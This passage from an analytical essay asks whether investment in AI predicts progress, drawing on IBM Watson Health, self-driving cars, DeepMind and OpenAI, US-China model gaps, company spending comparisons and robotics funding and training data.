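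Medicine was the most ambitious use of Watson. IBM formed Watson Health in 2015 and bought medical data and software companies, including Merge Healthcare for $1 billion and Truven Health Analytics for $2.6 billion, according to DOTmed's *IBM has sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health*. John Kelly, a senior IBM executive, called it a "bet the ranch" move, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ChannelE2E's *IBM Sells Portion of Watson Health Business to Francisco Partners* (2022).

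IBM's Watson disappointed hospitals. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise on cancer treatment, then put the project on hold in 2016. In 2018 the health news site STAT cited internal IBM documents showing that specialists had found examples of unsafe and incorrect advice. IBM had trained the system largely on invented patient cases rather than real ones.

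Winning at *Jeopardy!* was weak evidence that Watson could recommend cancer treatments. A quiz question has one agreed answer, which someone has usually written down, but doctors often disagree about the best treatment for a cancer patient. Patient records are also incomplete, and nobody learns what would have happened under a different treatment. More money could not easily supply the missing answers.

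In April 2019, five years after the business unit opened, IBM stopped developing its Watson drug-discovery tools because of poor sales. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of the health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The price was more than $1 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*. If the price was only slightly above $1 billion, IBM recovered little more than a quarter of what it had paid for Truven and Merge alone, though it also had several years of income from them.

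Annual revenue at IBM's health unit passed $1 billion, but an analyst told the technology site EnterpriseAI (2022) that part of it came from companies IBM had bought. Most of the large sums IBM spent went to buying existing businesses, so they paid for little new research. The spending reflected what IBM's managers hoped for and was poor evidence of how fast the technology was improving.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months after IBM agreed to the sale. Computers that answer questions in ordinary language reached a mass market within Rometty's ten-year timeframe, but through a different company and a different method.

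### Self-driving cars

Estimates of investment in self-driving cars are rough. The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion between August 2014 and June 2017, and McKinsey put the total at about $100 billion by 2022. The Brookings figure includes takeovers, such as Intel's $15.3 billion purchase of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, so comparing the two figures does not show how investment changed over time.

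Companies gave specific dates for their self-driving services. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021. General Motors, which had bought the startup Cruise, planned to start a large service in 2019. In 2018 Jaguar Land Rover and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, announced plans to build up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day. The first were to join Waymo's service in 2020.

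None of this happened on time. By 2021 Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver, but only in a small service near Phoenix. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were a long way off and that it might not need to develop the technology itself. Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

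Waymo kept going and now provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It operates in 13 areas of the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). That is a real business, but a million trips a day would be seven million a week, about 14 times as many.

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7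 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

Such comparisons require care because people don't report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers had to adjust for this difference in reporting. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles from earlier years may not reflect how the cars drive now. He added that remote staff help the cars when they have trouble.

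Driverless cars still have trouble with rare situations. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had already paused them earlier that year, after similar incidents in May, and the changes it made then did not solve the problem.

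These failures help explain why the early forecasts were wrong. A car that handles 99% of trips makes an impressive demonstration, but a fleet of them giving half a million rides a week would fail on 5,000. Engineers have to find the unusual situations, correct the software and check that the correction hasn't caused new mistakes. More money pays for more cars and engineers, but the engineers still have to wait for some of those situations to occur on the road.

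Growth has been hard to predict even since the service began to work. Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that at this rate Waymo could reach a million a week by early 2026, but by November 2026 weekly rides had only about doubled.

Investors in self-driving cars were mostly right that the technology could work, at least in mapped cities with remote help. They were wrong about when, and many backed the wrong company. The two mistakes are connected because a long delay can cost more than a company is willing to spend. If a company spends $1.5 billion a year and its service arrives six years late, the delay costs it another $9 billion before the service earns anything. Alphabet could afford to keep funding its project for that long, but Ford and General Motors chose to stop funding theirs.

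### Deep learning

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a British startup working on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, for a reported $400 million to $500 million. Google had just agreed to pay far more, $3.2 billion, for Nest, a maker of thermostats and smoke alarms, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. The article counted DeepMind as the latest in a run of robotics purchases, so even an attentive observer could have missed why it mattered.

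MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) put the price of DeepMind at more than $400 million for about a dozen deep-learning researchers, or over $33 million each. To pay that much, Google must have thought they knew something valuable. Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, described the purchase mainly as a way to predict what users of Google's products wanted, but DeepMind became best known for quite different achievements. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and its work on predicting the shapes of proteins won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

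In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, less than half of what IBM had paid for Truven. The two companies said they hoped to build artificial general intelligence but gave no date. OpenAI (2019) described it as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. OpenAI said it would rather license its technology than build a product, because building one "would mean changing our focus". Three years later it released ChatGPT, one of the fastest-growing products in history. OpenAI's leaders knew as much as anyone about the technology but did not foresee how it would make money.

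Neither sum covered the full cost of the work that followed. Google's payment went to DeepMind's shareholders, and running the lab cost a great deal more; DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018 alone. Microsoft went on to commit about $13 billion to OpenAI. The small early deals came before the large advances, but to fund those advances an investor would have needed to notice the early results and keep increasing the budget as the results improved.

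OpenAI had good reason to expect larger budgets to help. In its announcement, the company listed a major advance for every year since 2012, from image recognition to writing text, and attributed them all to neural networks with increasing computing power. The makers of expert systems had no comparable record of getting better results from larger machines.

### Direction, timing and winners

The table separates the two parts of the 1980s boom. For deep learning, the years run from each deal.

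| Wave and starting year | Money | Promise | After about five years | After about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | about $400 million | working AI by 1992 | experimental machines | parallel computers with few buyers |
| Expert systems, about 1985 | about $1 billion in 1985 | programs as good as human experts, no agreed date | leading vendors in trouble | wide use in large firms, little profit (1993) |
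| IBM Watson, 2014 | $1 billion, plus several billion for health companies | $10 billion a year within ten years | drug-discovery tools dropped | most of the health business gone |
| Self-driving cars, about 2016 | $80–100 billion by 2022 | commercial services by 2019–2021 | a small service near Phoenix | over 500,000 rides a week, all at one company in this comparison |
| Deep learning, 2014 and 2019 | $400–500 million, then $1 billion | no date | AlphaGo; ChatGPT | protein prediction; too early to say for OpenAI |

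Earlier investment was a fair guide to the direction of progress, since people eventually got much of what they had paid for. Computers now understand ordinary language, and some cars drive themselves. But this kind of guide is little use for forecasting the next five years. Computers that could hold a conversation on almost any subject arrived about 30 years after Japan's deadline, by a method that the investors of the 1980s had mostly ignored.

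Every promised date proved too early, but progress doesn't always take longer than investors expect. Deep learning advanced faster than most people had predicted in 2014 or 2019. It mattered more whether money could buy what was in short supply. Expert systems needed rules that only scarce specialists could write, Watson needed reliable answers to medical questions, and self-driving cars needed experience of rare events. Deep learning mostly needed more computing power, which companies can buy.

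Today's spending is mainly on computing power, so in this respect it looks more like spending on deep learning in 2019 than on expert systems in 1985. The resemblance is weaker for deployment, because an AI agent that handles a company's accounts has to cope with rare cases, as a self-driving car does, and its developers may take years to find those cases.

Investment was worst at predicting which firms would gain. IBM's question-answering machine was famous, but OpenAI built the one that succeeded. Ford and General Motors spent billions on robotaxis and then left the market to others. In the 1980s, a person who had seen only the early funding would have had trouble telling the expert systems industry from the relational database industry. Expert systems and relational databases, which store information in linked tables, both began as bold ideas with university startups behind them. Communications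 of the ACM reports that the database companies thrived, in contrast to expert systems, and that one of them, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

### Why famous cases give no base rate

A base rate, the share of all similar cases that turn out a certain way, is a good starting point for a forecast. But these four cases are well known because they turned out dramatically, so they are not a random sample of investment waves and can't reliably show whether booms usually disappoint. Railways and telecoms, which often appear in the same discussions, have the same problem.

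Suppose that half of all investment waves deliver what they promised on time. If writers retell half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, then out of 100 waves they will describe 25 failures and five successes, and readers will think the success rate is 17%. If they prefer success stories to the same degree, readers will think it is 83%. In general,

apparent success rate = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

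where *p* is the true rate, *s* is the chance that someone retells a success and *f* is the chance that someone retells a failure. Nobody knows *s* or *f*, so we cannot work backwards to *p*.

Phillips says openly that she picked the AI industry of the 1980s because it had many failures compared with successes. That suits a thesis about the mistakes companies make, but it means her cases can't be used to estimate how often companies fail. People she interviewed also told her that they stopped calling a program AI once it succeeded. Successes that lose the label drop out of the record, which makes the history of AI look worse than it was.

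The deep learning deals have the opposite bias, since people remember DeepMind and OpenAI because they succeeded. Element AI, a Canadian startup whose backers were also betting on deep learning, rarely appears in histories of AI investment. It raised about $257 million and was sold in 2020 for a reported $230 million.

Even a random sample this small would be weak evidence. The Fifth Generation, Watson and self-driving cars all missed dated promises, but if half of all such promises came true, three chosen at random would all fail one time in eight. The cases also overlap, because DARPA's vehicle project was part of the 1980s boom and research it funded at Carnegie Mellon helped later work on self-driving cars.

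To estimate how often waves of investment predicted progress, researchers would need to set a rule for choosing cases before looking at the results, such as including every technology in which investment tripled within three years. They would then need to collect the forecasts made at the time and check each one after the same number of years. The cases would include successes, such as relational databases and DeepMind, as well as those that disappointed investors, such as expert systems and Element AI.

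## Do the firms and countries that spend more make faster progress?

Annual statistics cover ordinary years as well as famous booms, and they let us compare countries and companies that spent very different amounts in the same year.

### Investment from 2013 to 2025

Stanford HAI publishes totals for corporate AI investment, which leave out capital expenditure, going back to 2013.

| Year | Corporate AI investment, billions of dollars | Change from previous year |
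|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | – |
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

Investment fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so two of the best-known advances in AI came while investment was falling.

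A delay between spending and results doesn't explain this. If the record investment of 2021 had paid for ChatGPT and GPT-4, the low investment of 2022 and 2023 should have slowed progress in 2024 and 2025. But Epoch AI found that after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, the best score on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year. Models without that ability improved by only 6 points a year.

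The 2021 peak came mainly from takeovers. Spending on mergers and acquisitions rose from $39.8 billion in 2020 to $175.4 billion in 2021, an increase almost as large as the increase in total investment. Interest rates were close to zero and technology shares were expensive, so companies could buy others cheaply with borrowed money or new shares. Startups of every kind were also raising record sums, which suggests the boom had little to do with AI in particular. After central banks raised interest rates in 2022, spending on takeovers of AI companies fell by more than half, to $82.3 billion in 2023, while private investment fell by 28%.

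None of this had much effect on the computing power available to frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which would cost less than $40 million at today's chip rental prices. Even if the training cost ten times as much on the older chips of 2022, that would be under 0.2% of corporate investment that year. Investment in 2024 was no higher than in 2022, yet xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, used about 17 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

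### Money also follows progress

Hyperscalers' annual capital expenditure has more than doubled since ChatGPT came out, and private investment in AI startups more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Investors were responding to ChatGPT, which had shown that hundreds of millions of people would use a chatbot, and to GPT-4, which had shown that a larger model could do noticeably more. Progress led to the spending here (reverse causation), but a chart of the two rising together would look much the same if spending had led to progress.

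Investment can both lead to progress and result from it. Microsoft's early money helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, whose success brought in more money, which paid for later models. Looking at whether spending or progress came first doesn't fully separate cause from effect, because investors act on what they expect. A developer that has seen a promising experiment may order chips before the public sees any progress.

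Two series that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. A correlation of 1 means that two series move together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The 13 AI investment totals in the table have a correlation of 0.86 with the calendar year, so anything that rose by the same amount every year, such as a person's age, has the same correlation with AI investment.

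Comparing year-to-year changes removes most of the shared trend, but the table has only 12 of them. By the usual standard, a correlation across 12 pairs must be at least about 0.58 to be statistically significant. A researcher would also have to decide how long spending takes to affect progress. Trying several delays and keeping the one that fits best would make a chance match more likely.

### The United States and China

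Comparing countries in the same year avoids the problem of shared trends. In 2025, private investors put 23 times as much money into AI in the United States as in China, but that ratio depends heavily on what is counted.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 |
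| Private AI investment, 2013–2025 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 5.7 |
| The same, plus China's guidance funds for 2000–2023 | $757.3 billion | $315.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Share of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 |

The fourth row is a rough calculation. It adds the $184 billion that Chinese state funds put into AI companies to a private total that covers different years. It may also count some deals twice, and it leaves out American government money. None of the four investment rows includes what ByteDance and Alibaba spend on AI out of their own revenue, although both companies make some of China's best models.

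Computing power is a better measure of what developers have to work with. The shares in the last row, from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, may understate China's access to chips because Chinese companies also rent computers abroad and some chips arrive illegally. Trade data suggest that smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Even before adjusting for this, the sevenfold advantage in computing power is much smaller than 23-fold.

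The gap between the two countries' models has been small on some tests. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview scored 1,464, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. On Arena's scale, a lead of *d* points means that

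chance of winning a vote = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so a lead of 39 points corresponds to winning about 56% of votes. The percentage gap has no such meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the chances of winning unchanged but reduce the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%.

Epoch AI notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to its cheaper version, GPT-5 mini, only about 56% of the time. But GPT-5 scored almost six points higher on Epoch AI's own index, which is about five months of progress at 14 points a year. One pair of models gives only a rough conversion, but it shows that a lead of "2.7%" could amount to several months.

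Direct estimates of the delay are similar. Epoch AI found that, from 2023 to about the end of 2025, American developers made every model with a record score on its index, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with delays ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed models on average.

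More recent evidence on the gap between US and Chinese models is mixed. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 6% in June. By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese startup Moonshot, ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship model until June, in Arena's text ranking. But in British and American government tests of cyberattack skills, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the best US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that China's lag could reach nine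 months.

Chinese developers are therefore close behind on popular tests and further behind on some difficult ones. Even a nine-month lag is surprisingly short given how much less computing power they have.

### What DeepSeek showed

The Chinese startup DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download it. A week later, the company's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's sudden success wiped $1 trillion off the value of US technology stocks, as investors wondered whether good models needed so many chips.

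Epoch AI estimated that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and that training Grok 3, released four weeks later, took 3.5 × 10^26, or about 88 times as many. But the two models scored nearly the same on Epoch AI's index, 139.3 for R1 and 138.7 for Grok 3.

But that comparison is unusually favorable to DeepSeek, because R1's score reflects a powerful new method, training a model to reason at length, that would soon improve its rivals too. OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model, is a closer match. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training o1 took ten times as much compute as training R1. These figures also cover only the training that produced the finished model, so they leave out DeepSeek's experiments and failed attempts.

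DeepSeek also benefited from following OpenAI, which had shown in September 2024 that reasoning models worked. Other developers then knew the idea was worth pursuing and could skip some of the experiments that OpenAI had needed. Several had their own reasoning models within months. Economists call it a spillover when one company pays for research and others gain from it.

The research-speed formula Greenblatt uses suggests how large the spillovers may be. With equal labor, a developer with ten times the research compute should make progress about 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). In three years, its rival would make only as much progress as the leader makes in about 13 months, and so fall nearly two years further behind. A tenfold gap in compute is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Chinese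 models were only about seven months behind on average, so their developers must have made up most of the difference in some other way, unless the formula greatly overstates the importance of compute.

One way to make progress with less spending is to train a model on a rival's answers, a practice often called distillation. When DeepSeek trained a smaller Alibaba model on answers from its own R1 model, the smaller model scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%. On a test of graduate-level science, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI thinks distillation can make a developer's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times.

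Open publication also helps China catch up. Most Chinese labs release their code and model weights, according to *Two Loops* (2026) from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China. Chinese developers can build directly on their competitors' work. American developers can too, so open models help the whole field advance.

China also has excellent researchers, so copying is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek invented some widely used methods of its own, and nearly all the researchers behind its five main papers had studied or trained in China, according to a Hoover Institution report described by Fortune (2026).

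### Meta and Anthropic

Among companies, Meta and Anthropic contrast most sharply. Meta (2026) reported total costs of $51.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss, implying costs of about $17.6 billion. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored both companies' models in November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*; *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*).

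| | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, July–September 2026 | $34.9 billion of capex | $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure |
| Total costs, July–September 2026 | $51.6 billion | about $17.6 billion |
| Model | Muse Wonder | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Artificial Analysis score | 44 | 65 |

Meta spent about three times as much and had a much weaker model. The score doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full, which Meta released at the same time, so the gap may be smaller than it appears in the table.

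But the spending figures do not measure the same thing. Anthropic mostly rents its computers, while Meta buys many of its own. If Meta used $34.9 billion of servers for six years, the cost would average about $1.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's $9.9 billion is mostly the cost of using computers for one quarter. To compare the two companies, we would need to know how many chips each was running and how many of them its researchers could use.

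Many of Meta's chips also serve its advertising business. Better advertising may be an excellent investment, but it doesn't raise Muse Wonder's score. Capex also excludes researchers' pay, which is a large part of Meta's effort to catch up. Much of the equipment bought in 2026 came too late for a model released that October. Mark Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", so the comparison is between a recent entrant and a company that has specialized in such models for years.

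OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to compare because both are frontier developers that rent most of their computing power. In 2025 OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion. By November 2026 their best models were roughly level on Epoch AI's index, so spending 2.4 times as much had not given OpenAI a lasting lead, though part of that money went to serving many more users.

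Even training compute doesn't reliably predict which developer will have the better model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, less than a seventh as many, though it calls these estimates speculative. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 150, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4. Differences in methods and data can evidently outweigh a large difference in spending.

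Reaching the frontier still takes a lot of money. These leading developers had all already spent billions of dollars, so comparing only them hides much of the effect of spending. Height is similarly a poor guide to which professional basketball player will score the most points, because almost everyone in the league is tall, but it matters a great deal for getting into the league. Universities have plenty of talented researchers but now rarely produce a notable model on their own.

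### What the comparisons can identify

Comparisons between rivals can show who uses money well, but they can't show how much faster the whole field moves when everyone spends more. Suppose a developer improves by *a* for each unit of its own spending and by *b* for each unit of its rival's spending, because it can learn from the rival. Then

gap between the developers = (*a* − *b*) × difference in their spending

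improvement if both spend one unit more = *a* + *b*

Suppose an extra unit of spending by one developer improves its own AI by *a* = 1 and its rival's by *b* = 0.8. Its lead widens by only 0.2, but if both developers spend an extra unit, each improves by 1.8. A small gap between the United States and China could therefore mean that American spending has a large effect on progress in both countries, or, if *a* and *b* are both close to zero, that it has a small effect. A forecast of overall AI progress depends on *a* + *b*, which we can't infer from the size of the gap.

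The ideal test would give extra computing power to developers chosen at random. US export controls are the nearest thing to it, because they limit China's supply of advanced chips for reasons that have little to do with any one Chinese lab's ability. If the gap between American and Chinese models widens as the United States installs more chips, that would be evidence that computing power matters. But American developers are also trying to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, which could widen the gap by itself. Researchers could separate the two effects by looking at Chinese developers that never relied on such answers. If those developers also fell behind, a shortage of chips would be the more likely cause.

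## What does the money going into robotics show?

Language models work with text and code, which computers can copy and often check very easily. Robots have to move real objects, and their mistakes can break things or hurt people. Robotics is therefore a good test of whether investment also leads to progress where extra chips are not enough.

### Three totals for 2025

Estimates of investment in robotics in 2025 range from Stanford HAI's $7.8 billion to PitchBook's $27.6 billion (Javaheri, 2026, *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*). In March 2026, F-Prime's *State of Robotics* (2026) put the total at $20.4 billion. F-Prime has since raised its estimate to $22.1 billion, according to *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026).

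| Source | 2025 total | Region | What counts as robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | $7.8 billion | worldwide | AI companies that work on robots, with separate categories for self-driving cars ($7.9 billion), defense ($5.3 billion) and drones ($1.4 billion) |
| F-Prime | $22.1 billion | Americas, Europe and Israel | robots of all kinds, self-driving vehicles, military drones, sensors and other parts |
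| PitchBook | $27.6 billion | worldwide | robots of all kinds, military drones, surgical machines, automated factories and parts |

Stanford HAI's four categories add up to $22.5 billion, almost the same as F-Prime's total, but the match is a coincidence. F-Prime found only $0.9 billion for self-driving vehicles, about a ninth of Stanford HAI's figure. Faisal calls F-Prime's total global, but its figures for earlier years match those in the March report, which left out China.

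Much of this money has little to do with machines that could do a wide range of physical work. Of the $20.4 billion F-Prime first counted, $6.3 billion went to defense and $6.1 billion to humanoids and general-purpose robot models. PitchBook's total includes $6.2 billion for drones. An investor in a drone maker may be expecting more military orders, which isn't evidence about whether a robot will soon be able to clear a table. Funding for humanoids and general-purpose models is growing fast, though, up from only $0.3 billion in 2023.

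F-Prime projects $60.7 billion of robotics investment for 2026, of which it had recorded $50.7 billion by the end of September. Waymo raised $16 billion of that in one round, or about two-fifths of the projected increase over 2025. Without that round, the nine-month total is still $34.7 billion, far more than in all of 2025. F-Prime is a venture capital firm and gains when other investors become enthusiastic about robotics, so its projection for the rest of the year deserves more caution than its count of completed deals.

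About four-fifths of the money going into robotics comes in rounds of $100 million or more. Between 2023 and 2025, rounds above $150 million grew from $3.6 billion to $13.5 billion in F-Prime's data, while rounds below $50 million stayed at about $3 billion. In PitchBook's data, total investment doubled in 2025, but the number of deals rose by only 19%. As with AI startups in general, a few dozen large deals account for most of the growth.

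Robotics is still a small part of the AI boom. Robotics startups raised $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Crunchbase data in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*. That is about 6% of all venture funding in the quarter. Even F-Prime's projection for the whole year is less than Amazon's capital expenditure between July and September.

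### Who is paying

Some of the largest backers hardly appear in these totals, because they pay for robots out of their own revenue. Tesla is converting car production lines in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid and aims to build one million a year. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, whose Atlas humanoid is entering production. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, most of which move shelves and packages on wheels. In October 2025 SoftBank agreed to buy the robot division of the Swiss company ABB for $5.4 billion, a deal that F-Prime also leaves out of its totals.

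Large companies invest in startups as well. CapitalG, an Alphabet fund, led a $600 million round in 2025 for Physical Intelligence, which makes models that control other companies' robots. SoftBank and Nvidia backed its rival Skild AI, which raised $1.4 billion this year. Nvidia also owns part of Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, and sells the chips that such companies use to train and run their models. Amazon has invested in Agility, whose humanoid Digit carries plastic crates in warehouses. SoftBank led a $220 million round in 2021 for Agile Robots, a Munich company that makes robot arms and hands and has since added a humanoid.

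China makes most humanoid robots. Its two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, each shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, while Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026). Unitree made a profit of about 278 million yuan (roughly $40 million) on revenue of 1.7 billion yuan, PureSource News reports. Yet investors value Figure at $39 billion, more than any other robotics startup, and that valuation depends almost entirely on robots it has yet to build.

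### Google's first attempt

Google has invested heavily in robotics before. In the second half of 2013 it bought eight robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, famous for machines that could run and keep their balance, and Schaft, a Japanese maker of humanoids. Andy Rubin, who had created the Android phone software, ran the project but left Google in 2014. The companies built very different machines, and no common product emerged. In 2017 Alphabet sold Boston Dynamics to SoftBank, which sold control of it to Hyundai in 2021 at a valuation of $1.1 billion.

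The purchases gave Google excellent hardware and engineers, but nobody knew how to make a robot handle tasks it had not been programmed for, and buying more companies could not fix that. Ten years later, in 2023, Google DeepMind took an important step with RT-2, which controlled a robot arm using a model that had also learned from text and pictures on the web. It succeeded at 62% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 32% for the previous model. Google DeepMind is now due to receive some of the first new Atlas robots from Boston Dynamics, which Google sold.

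### The technical bet

RT-2 is an early vision-language-action model, the type behind much of today's investment. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the general design, in which a single model takes in images and a written instruction and produces movements. In robotics, a policy is a program that chooses a robot's movements.

The model starts with pictures from the robot's cameras, the current positions of its joints and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". One part of the model has learned from the web what cups and sinks look like. Another part turns that information into a short series of movements, often lasting about a second. The robot carries them out, takes new pictures and repeats this until it finishes. To train the model, engineers record people doing tasks with a robot, then adjust the model until it predicts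 the movements those people made.

Investors hope that such models will improve with more data and computing power, as language models did. Generalist, an American startup, has tested this idea more directly than most. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Generalist's GEN-1 model learned from more than 500,000 hours of physical work. GEN-1 raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%. That matters a great deal for longer jobs. If a job has ten steps and each must succeed, the chance of finishing it is

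0.64^10 ≈ 1% with the old model, and 0.99^10 ≈ 90% with the new one.

But better methods probably also contributed a great deal to this gain, as they have elsewhere in AI. The previous model had already learned from about 270,000 hours of data, so the data roughly doubled while the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. In language models, doubling the data reduces errors only slightly.

In August 2026, Generalist's GEN-1.5 learned new tasks from a single demonstration lasting three to 12 seconds, without further training. In another test, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot used the banana to sweep. A few seconds of demonstration cannot teach a robot how to grip or push, so the model must already have had those skills and only needed to learn which ones to use.

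### Why robot data are scarce

Language models were trained on trillions of words that people had already written, but there was no comparable record of how hands and arms move during ordinary work. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* predicts that the speed of future advances will depend partly on the supply of high-quality training data.

As a rough comparison, a person who read nonstop for 500,000 hours would get through about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what the largest language models are trained on. An hour of video holds more detail than an hour of reading, but much of that detail is repetitive.

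The most direct way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot with hand controllers or a headset while it records its camera images and movements. Each hour of data takes an hour of a worker's time and an hour on an expensive robot. Some companies instead have workers record tasks without a robot, using hand-held grippers with cameras. Others use simulated robots, which are cheap but never behave quite like real ones.

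Video of people is even easier to collect. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure plans to spend $1 billion in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores such as folding laundry. If each hour cost $20 in total, that would buy 50 million hours, 100 times as many as GEN-1 used. A month into the program, Figure's robots succeeded at chores six times as often as before. That could mean their success rate rose from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%, and only the second would make a robot useful at home.

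Robotics companies can buy the training data they lack. Figure can hire thousands of people at once and film them folding laundry, whereas self-driving car companies had to wait for rare events to happen on the road. It is less certain that film of human hands is the right kind of data.

Companies that use robots still have to supply their own data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload recordings of their task, use them to adapt the company's model, and run the adapted model over the internet. This takes much less work than programming a robot from scratch, but a chatbot can answer a new customer's first question without being adapted first.

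### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Success rates depend heavily on how much a test resembles the training. Three studies from 2026, *WLA³*, *LM-X* and *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested the same model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

| Study | Test | π0.5 | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WLA³* | six tasks after training on them, with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds | 66% | 82% |
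| *LM-X* | seven tasks on four types of robot, after training on each task | 36% | 74% |
| *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* | common-sense tasks without training on them | 30% or less on every task | 30% or less on every task |

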